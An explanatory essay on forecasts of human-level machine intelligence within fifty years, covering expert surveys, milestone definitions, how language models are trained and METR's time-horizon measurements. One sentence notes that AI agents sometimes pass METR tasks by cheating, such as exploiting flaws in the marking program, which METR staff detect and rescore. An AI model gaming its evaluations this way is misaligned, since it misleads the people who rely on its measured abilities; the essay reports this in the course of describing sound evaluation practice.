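# Human-level machine intelligence within fifty years: the forecasts, and the dispute over simulated and genuine understanding

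## The fifty-year question and the terms it depends on

Human-level machine intelligence is the idea of a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. Mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have argued about whether and when it will arrive since at least 1950, when Alan Turing forecast how well computers would hold a conversation in fifty years. Some sceptics think such a machine will never be built, or not for centuries. Others think the date doesn't matter, because a machine, however able, would only simulate reasoning and could never originate an idea. A fifty-year forecast made in 2026 runs to about 2076.

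The subject combines two questions. The first is a matter of forecasting, whether by about 2076 some machine will do what people can do. The second is whether such a machine would understand or only simulate understanding.

Suppose that in 2050 a machine outscores every human candidate on every professional examination, from medicine and law to structural engineering, and then does the work, producing diagnoses and contracts that hold up as well as those of good practitioners. A philosopher who thinks understanding requires consciousness could have predicted all of this in 2026 and still deny, without contradicting herself, that the machine understands a word of the medical exam. Her opponent might hold that today's programs already understand a fair amount of algebra, but that no program will be able to do the whole of a judge's job within fifty years.

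In the example, the machine must do a doctor's work as well as pass the exams. An exam tests knowledge on paper for a few hours, whereas patients leave out relevant facts and return months later with different problems. Exam results alone would not settle whether the forecast had come true, let alone whether the machine genuinely understood medicine.

Forecasters often set aside the question about understanding. In a note to AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project tells readers who object to the word "understands" to replace it with "behaves as if it understands". The group adds that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found the field, thinks the systems do understand, and that its scenario does not depend on whether he is right.

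A forecast can reasonably set aside whether a machine genuinely understands, up to a point. Some sceptics say that a machine without understanding will fail whenever the situation is new, which is a prediction about behaviour that evidence from the next few years could disprove. Others say that the machine will succeed everywhere and still not understand, but an engineer could not measure the understanding they say is missing. People switch between these positions, sometimes within a paragraph, so it helps to ask which one they are defending.

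### Simulation, understanding, origination

Simulating a process means reproducing its behaviour or structure in another medium. The simulation may or may not be a real instance of that process. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet, but a phone app that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. Much of the dispute over machine reasoning is about whether it is more like the storm model or the calculator app.

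"Understanding" has two senses here. Functional understanding is judged by whether a system can explain something, apply it, carry it over to an unfamiliar case, and notice and correct a mistake. Intrinsic understanding requires something beyond function, such as meaning for the system itself. The philosopher in the example denied that the machine had intrinsic understanding, but her bet depended on something close to functional understanding. Behavioural tests bear directly on functional understanding, but they cannot settle by themselves whether a system has the intrinsic kind. Anyone who believes in intrinsic understanding allows that two systems could behave alike and still differ in it.

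Origination means producing an idea that did not come from the system's makers, its training material or its user. A historian or specialist can check for it, at least in principle, by searching the earlier literature for the idea. Unlike intrinsic understanding, origination is part of what the forecast predicts. Scientists are paid partly for new ideas, so a machine that could not have any would fall short of human level under every definition that covers research.

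### A forecast is a spread of probability over years

A careful forecaster spreads probability over all the years in which the event might happen, rather than naming one year. The 50% date is the year in which the running total of those probabilities reaches one half, meaning she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. When the spread has a long tail into the future, as it usually does, the single most likely year comes earlier than the 50% date.

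Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published an estimate with such a tail in the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Lifland gave a 10% chance that an AI able to replace a leading project's entire coding staff would exist by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart and the last two more than fifty, so reporting only the 2032 median would leave out most of the forecast. Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates.

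Group forecasts add a step. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way each person supplied three points. The group fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, the cumulative gamma distribution

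F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where t is the number of years from now, k sets the curve's shape and θ stretches it in time. It then averaged everybody's curves, and the 50% date of the group is the year in which the average crosses one half.

If half of a group is nearly sure that human-level machine intelligence will arrive in the 2030s and the other half is nearly sure it will arrive in the 2120s, the average curve stays close to 50% for most of a century, and a few people switching sides can shift the group's 50% date by decades. The method also cannot represent the answer "never", because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. Yet 3.9% of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 thought general AI was unachievable, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

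The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and asks it separately whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as the panel defines it, will exist before 2100. The headline median date of 2050 assumes that it will, as do the 25% chance by 2039 and the 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance gives roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional 50% date in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people, but the unconditional date is still several years after 2050.

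The fifty-year question concerns the probability that human-level machine intelligence will arrive by 2076. Arrival by then can be plausible even if its probability is well below one half. In the most distant forecast from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of such forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the same forecast gave a 20% chance by 2079. On the slowest reading of the survey, then, the chance within fifty years is roughly one in five.

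Most people take a one-in-five chance seriously when the stakes are high. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of the engineers think will explode. Nobody would board it just because the engineers disagree. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that defence planners reason the same way. They prepare for contingencies they consider unlikely, such as a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on the odds.

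Even lower probabilities can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether, in the next few years, AI might progress as much in two years as it did in 2018–2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI-forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), yet the report still treats the uncertainty as a serious planning problem. With so low a threshold, almost any conceivable outcome counts as plausible if nobody gives a number, so "plausible by 2076" is useful only with a rough probability and some account of how the outcome would come about. To refute the claim, a sceptic has to show that the probability is at most a few per cent, not merely below half.

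### What event? The milestones in use

A forecast of human-level machine intelligence means little without a definition of the term. AI Impacts has polled researchers since 2016 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as tax returns, but AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also tells them to "think feasibility, not adoption," so a machine that could do the work counts even if the law forbids its use.

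An older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined HLMI much more weakly, as machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." AI Impacts' definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues at RAND quote the weaker definition and at one point attach it to AI Impacts' numbers, which are based on the stronger one.

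AI Impacts asks other respondents about a second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL). FAOL is reached when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", again better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues read this as requiring economic deployment, but the definition requires only that the machines "could be built". In the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026, the 50% date for FAOL was 56 years later than the one for HLMI, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The two milestones ought to arrive at about the same time, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours observes. The survey's own researchers do not know why the gap is so large.

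LEAP defines AGI more narrowly and exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The standard is professionals' performance in 2025, so later improvements by workers do not raise it. A footnote to the institute's announcement instead defines AGI as beating top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of performance but a vaguer share of tasks. The panellists are also forecasting their own judgement, because AGI counts as achieved when more than half of them agree that it has been.

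The forecasting site Metaculus, where hundreds of people post predictions, has a four-part test for AGI. A single system must pass as human in a long conversation with judges trying to expose it, use a robot body to assemble an intricate model car, score high on exam questions from many fields, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. 80,000 Hours finds this test both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags, so a system that could do any desk job might fail on the model car. But the test doesn't cover long projects or new scientific insight, and a system could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

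The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. The hard part is "research taste", skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. On this skill, the project compares the SAR with a staff on which every human is as skilled as the top researcher. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is broader. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks." In its 2025 model, the project required that a TED-AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do all of these jobs at once, but it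 must be able to do any tenth of them at once using half of the country's AI computing power.

| Milestone | Whom the machine must match or beat | Physical work | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers, at every task | Included | Cheaper than people | No error rate |
| FAOL | Human workers, in every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people | No error rate |
| LEAP's AGI | 90th-percentile professional, on 90% of tasks | Left out | Up to five times human labour | No error rate; a tenth of tasks exempt |
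| Metaculus's AGI | Pass marks on four tests | One robotic test | No limit | Pass marks, on short tasks only |
| SAR | Top human AI researchers | Left out | No limit in the definition | No error rate |
| TED-AI | Top experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Left out | A ceiling on computing power | No error rate; 5% of remote jobs exempt |

Of these, LEAP's AGI comes nearest to human-level machine intelligence in the general sense, since it concerns intellectual work and compares the machine with good practitioners. HLMI is a stricter standard, and a person could sensibly give it a date decades later. Looser definitions lead to earlier dates. The Cybernews poll used a definition close to "does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, including some it did not train for", and 22.3% of the researchers polled said such a system already exists.

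The reliability column is nearly blank, which matters because a system can outperform the average surgeon overall and still, once in a thousand operations, make an error that no surgeon would make. The evaluation organisation METR, however, does specify success rates. It measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time.

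Every milestone in the table also concerns what some system can do, which may precede any visible change in the world by years. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably changes productivity or jobs. Electric motors took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software spreads faster, but robots do not. In an interview reported in the Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*, Tao Lin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who expects machines to match the best experts in almost every field by the end of 2027, said that replacing physical labour would still require companies to build better robots and then billions of them. So an economist who sees no large effect on jobs before 2045 and an engineer who expects AGI in 2030 may both be right.

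Most of these forecasts are also conditional. AI Impacts tells its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work. The unconditional probability for 2076 is lower, because wars, bans or slumps could delay progress.

### How engineers make a current system

Nearly all the systems in dispute are large language models. Each is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights to random values and then train the network to predict text. The training program cuts an enormous body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and shows the network a passage up to some point. The network returns a probability for every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next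 token the probability p, its penalty is −log p, which is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

The network learns whatever lowers its penalty for predicting the next word badly, including rules of grammar and facts about the world that nobody programmed in. For example, it will better predict the word after "the killer was" in a murder mystery if it has kept track of the clues. Both sides of the dispute start from this. Sceptics think the machine only imitates the surface of human writing, while their opponents think the task is too demanding for surface imitation to do well.

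After this stage, a network does little but continue text, and it may respond to a question with five more questions. Engineers therefore train it further by showing it examples of good answers. They also have people compare pairs of its answers, then adjust the weights towards the kind that people prefer. More recently they have relied on tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a piece of software with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable. Models that write out long intermediate working succeed more often, so the working grows longer and better. The model itself writes the text that this training rewards, which complicates the old charge that a language model can only recombine what people wrote. The method works best where answers are easy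 to check, and the strengths of current systems match those areas fairly closely.

The last step is to use the model as an agent. Software lets the model issue commands, such as searching the web, opening a file or running a program. The software carries out each command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next command. This loop can run for minutes or days. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake finishes a hundred-step job only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Long time horizons therefore depend heavily on agents that notice and fix their own errors.

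### What the strongest systems do in late 2026

When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring 2026 survey on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured on software tasks was 1.5 hours. On May 8 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American job descriptions. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Work counted as a success if it was "minimally sufficient", a much lower standard than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional.

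AI agents can do much larger jobs when the results are easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes agents completing very large software projects with only moderately elaborate support, and treats tasks that need few new ideas as a separate class. By November, AI was speeding up AI research. METR spent months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

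The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures mislead. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November 2026, cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real work inside those companies is messier than benchmark tasks, and agents there finish much shorter tasks than the charts imply. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's measurements predicted. Naam attributes this to a selection effect, since benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and much everyday work can't be marked that way.

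Both accounts can be true of the same models, and they roughly agree on what people still do better. As Zvi summarises the AI Futures Project's latest thinking, human researchers are still needed for now because they have better ideas and research taste.

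## Reading surveys of researchers and forecasters

Most published dates for human-level machine intelligence come from asking people. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel it chose, and Metaculus takes predictions from anyone who opens an account. Their dates differ by decades. Some of that difference is real disagreement, but a good deal of it comes from how the questions are worded and how thousands of guesses are combined into one year.

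### From three guesses to one date

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find an address for from five leading AI conferences and one journal, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts paid respondents around $50 each and sent many reminders. 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those it contacted, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods by Katja Grace, who leads the project.

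Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire, because most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Respondents most often skipped the question of when a machine would be able to do the job of an AI researcher.

For questions about dates, the software also randomly assigns each person either to name years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities version) or to give probabilities for set years (the fixed-years version).

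Ines, an invented respondent, filled in the form in late 2023 and got the fixed-probabilities version. After reading the definition of HLMI, she answered 5, 20 and 50 years, meaning she saw a 10% chance of HLMI by 2028, a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports these as the median answers to that version of the question, based on the raw data.

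AI Impacts then looks for the gamma curve F that passes closest to Ines's three points. It tries values of the shape k and the stretch θ until it has made the following sum as small as it can:

[F(5) − 0.1]² + [F(20) − 0.5]² + [F(50) − 0.9]².

With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.7 years, the curve gives 10%, 51% and 89% for her three years, close to the probabilities she typed. It also gives a probability for every year she was not asked about, such as a 25% chance of HLMI within 10 years and 81% within 40.

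People who got the fixed-years version gave median chances of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Respondents were assigned a version at random, and both versions defined HLMI the same way, yet the typical answer for 2063 is 50% on the fixed-years version and 81% on the other. One plausible reason is that people with no firm view tend to write 50% when asked for a chance, and a round, imaginable number when asked for years. The effect shows up throughout the survey. AI Impacts averages the curves from both versions, so the published date is a compromise between two sets of answers that disagree.

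The aggregate forecast averages respondents' probabilities for each year. Averaging the years they gave would be useless, because a few people enter enormous numbers. In the fixed-probabilities version of the question, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, against a median of 50.

Even a mean of probabilities leans towards whoever is most confident. Suppose Ines puts the chance of the event by 2043 at about 50%, while her two colleagues put it at 2% and 5%. The mean is 19%, although two of the three think the event very unlikely by then. The median is 5%, which does not reflect how strongly Ines disagrees. In every question he examined, Adamczewski found that the mean is higher than the median in the early years, because a minority expects the milestone soon, and lower in the late years, because another minority thinks the milestone may never come.

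He also criticised the gamma curve. It has two adjustable numbers and each respondent gives three answers, so the curve often cannot match all three. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the curve fitted to that person's answers gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor in this way. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers exactly, the average for the whole group hardly changed, so the choice of curve matters far less than the wording of the question.

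### What the researchers have said since 2016

AI Impacts has run the survey four times. It collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Asked in | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
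| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the last round, got 2,052 replies, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. The 2022 survey's forecast date for HLMI appears as 2060 in some of AI Impacts' later writing.

The forecast date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, also gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation of labor. Hardly any of the change in the HLMI forecast came in the first three years. In 2019 a different team put similar questions to 296 researchers, some of whom had also taken part in 2016, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found no significant change in their HLMI forecasts.

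Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved about twelve years closer. ChatGPT came out during that time, but AI Impacts also changed its survey, inviting authors from six venues instead of two conferences. Some of the shift could therefore come from new respondents rather than changed minds. Grace notes that the wider pool gave much the same answers as before about the risk of human extinction, which is mildly reassuring, though that is a different question from when HLMI will arrive.

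The FAOL date has shifted more erratically. It moved later between 2016 and 2022, then moved 48 years earlier in a single year. One would expect such swings from an average curve that is nearly flat where it crosses one half.

### Every task, or every occupation

In each round FAOL has come at least half a century after HLMI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 2023 question blocks differ in two ways besides their definitions. Only the HLMI block includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents given the FAOL block answer questions about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before they reach the FAOL question.

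That order may matter a lot. Respondents who have just tried to imagine a machine operating on a patient have a hard case in mind when the next question asks about every occupation, while those who go straight to "every task" may think mostly of desk work. Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* suggests another reading, in which respondents expect people to keep machines out of at least one job, or expect that some human somewhere will still be able to do some work. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider only feasibility, but people filling in a long form do not always remember such an instruction.

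In an older poll, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) questioned people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50. By those estimates, going from 90% to 99% would take another 25 years. A researcher who reads "every task" as "practically every task" could therefore give a date decades earlier than one who takes "all occupations" literally.

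Adamczewski responded by treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question and pooling the answers with equal weight. He also used the median curve instead of the mean. The pooled forecast from the 2023 answers reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He acknowledges relying on judgement, and has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement but very low confidence in preferring the median.

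Part of the case for pooling is that people who cite the survey often quote only one of its two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave the HLMI date (2047) or the FAOL date (2116). Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The familiar claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 therefore depends on choosing the earlier of two answers, and quoting only 2116 makes the same mistake in the other direction.

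These curves give rough estimates for 2076. With the original method, Adamczewski's figures for HLMI are 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. A straight line between the last two points gives about 64% by 2076. For FAOL, his figures are 20% by 2051 and 50% by 2110, which gives about 33%, and the pooled forecast gives about 53%. The FAOL result is higher than the figure 80,000 Hours quotes for the same survey, 20% by 2079. The raw answers fit Adamczewski's figure better, since even in the fixed-years version, where people give later forecasts, the mean chance of FAOL within 50 years was 25%.

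The average also hides how far apart researchers are. The middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. They were more divided on FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people near 0% and another near 100%, with few in the middle. Hardly anyone in the group therefore holds a view close to its forecast of one in three by 2076. He acknowledges that part of the spread comes from the different wordings, so not all of it reflects settled disagreement between experts.

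### The expert panel and a vote on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel itself, from computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It questions them every month. About 1,400 especially engaged members of the public also answer, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had 1.7 million words of explanations to work through for the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

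The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see how their forecasts change. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. It asked again in the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

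In the eighth wave, experts also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does come by then. Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also gave 80%, with an even chance by 2047. Neither group gave a probability for 2076, but the experts' answers limit it to a fairly narrow range.

The experts' 75% date of 2065 puts the overall chance at 60% by then, and it cannot rise above 80% before 2100. If the remaining quarter of the conditional probability is spread evenly over the 35 years from 2065 to 2100, then 11 of those years have passed by 2076, and

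0.75 + 0.25 × 11/35 ≈ 0.83, and 0.80 × 0.83 ≈ 0.66.

The median answers imply about a 66% chance of AGI by 2076. Assuming an even spread probably makes this estimate a little too low, since the experts put more probability on the 2050s than on the 2080s and the tail is likely to thin out in the same way. Allowing for this would raise the figure towards 70%.

The 66% is close to the 64% that the 2023 survey implies for HLMI, but the two figures shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. The panel's AGI is easier to reach because it leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost five times as much as people, and the panel answered two and a half years later. Forecasters with identical views would have given the panel's milestone a noticeably higher probability than HLMI.

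The panel counts AGI as achieved once more than half of its members agree that it exists. Somebody has to decide whether the forecast came true, but this rule makes it a forecast of the panel's vote. If a system in 2060 met the definition in every occupation except a few that specialists argue about, the panel might not reach a majority, and the event would not count. The panel might also be impressed enough by a system that falls short of the definition to vote yes.

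An earlier question of this type was misread. The institute had described a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would say, when the time came, that reality most resembled it. The average expert's answer was 23%. The first report presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and a critic who writes as titotal helped to get it corrected. The report now states the result as the average expert's estimate that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction is described in a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

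An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. Another expert might answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that all her colleagues would call it rapid. The average answer doesn't distinguish between these two views. The AGI question is less open to this ambiguity because it asks for a probability, but anyone quoting 2050 should still say that it is the expected date of a majority verdict.

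### Metaculus and the older polls

Metaculus has the earliest date for AGI among the large public forecasts. In March 2026 its users expected "strong AGI", the version with the robotic test, to arrive around November 2033, according to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026). The date had recently moved later. Users can update their forecasts at any time, so the date can follow the news within days, which no survey of researchers can do. But they also choose which questions to answer, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to keep returning to a question about it.

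By January 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. In 1973 Donald Michie, one of the founders of British AI research, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Almost none of them expected machines with adult human intelligence within ten years. The rest were split fairly evenly among about twenty years, about fifty years and more than fifty.

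At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, the organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In reply, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Müller and Bostrom include that poll in their review of earlier work. In 2012 and 2013 they put their own questions to several groups of AI researchers and theorists and got 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, in Müller and Bostrom's weaker sense, by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

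These polls don't show that opinion swung from despair to confidence in six years, because they asked different audiences about different things. The form of the answer matters as much as the audience, and the 2006 poll let respondents answer "never", while AI Impacts' curves did not. The 3.9% who called general AI unachievable in the October 2026 Cybernews poll is far below the 41% who answered "never" in 2006, but the two figures aren't comparable because one poll surveyed an anniversary audience and the other surveyed people who publish on machine learning.

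Some polls ask about methods instead of dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said present methods are enough and 26.2% said they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought a breakthrough necessary for superintelligence, a system well beyond the best human experts.

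The two polls don't show that opinion has shifted, because "scaling up current approaches" is narrower than "present methods". With only 103 respondents, the Cybernews figures could also be off by ten points either way by chance.

Sceptics often cite such results as evidence that AGI is far away, but the same researchers' forecasts do not support that. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% think it needs a breakthrough, at least 18% must be in both groups, and they either expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened. Believing that present methods are not enough does not imply that better ones will take long to find.

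### Who answers, and when

Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. That seems likely in at least one respect, since people who think AI research is a dead end rarely make a career of publishing it. AI Impacts has some evidence on the separate question of whether people who reply to its survey differ from those who don't, mostly concerning the questions about human extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, and people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else.

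The evidence on dates is more limited. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who replied expected HLMI earlier. A sample without that bias would have given a somewhat earlier date.

A more important problem may be that the sample probably includes too few researchers from companies at the frontier of AI. As Portfolio notes, these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its addresses. Their researchers work with the strongest unreleased models every day, but they also have a financial and professional stake in the technology. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting. Including more company staff would very probably make the survey's dates earlier, but that alone would not make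 them more accurate.

Survey answers can also be out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts published its newest answers about 21 months after collecting them, and the respondents had seen none of the models released in 2025 or 2026. Even the panel's monthly questions can become outdated. In the eighth wave, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result for Mythos that was close to that figure.

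Grace calls the numbers rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. She defends collecting them on the grounds that governments and companies already rely on some guess about the date whenever they decide to hurry a technology or hold it back, and that the guesses of a few thousand well-informed people are often better than an unacknowledged one.

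## Projecting from measured trends in capability

Forecasters can rely less on guesses by measuring what AI systems do each year and extending the trend. A lasting measure is hard to find, because models soon get nearly full marks on any new test, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, and their scores on the harder test that replaces it can't go on the same graph. In March 2025, the evaluation organisation METR got round this problem by placing very easy and very hard tasks on a single scale, based on how long each takes a skilled person.

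### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks. Sixty-six take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. Another 157 are longer jobs, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the last five are machine-learning research problems on which an expert can make progress in eight hours. Every task has full instructions and a result that a program can score.

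METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a task's length from the time people take to complete it. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, its length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. When nobody has finished a task, or nobody has tried, a researcher estimates its length.

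The AI model then attempts each task six to eight times, using software that lets it run commands and edit files, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff look for attempts that passed by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the marking program, and rescore them. Then METR finds the curve that best fits that model's passes and fails:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

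When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over 3 hours. Those two points imply a success curve with a slope of about 0.85. On that curve, the model would pass 91% of attempts at tasks that take a person one hour, 64% at eight-hour tasks and 32% at 40-hour tasks.

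The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. METR says that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A 50% horizon of two hours describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always passed a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Difficulty is measured by how long a task would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code would often be much quicker.

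### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. It reached 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the last figure was 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos in May, it noted on its chart that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

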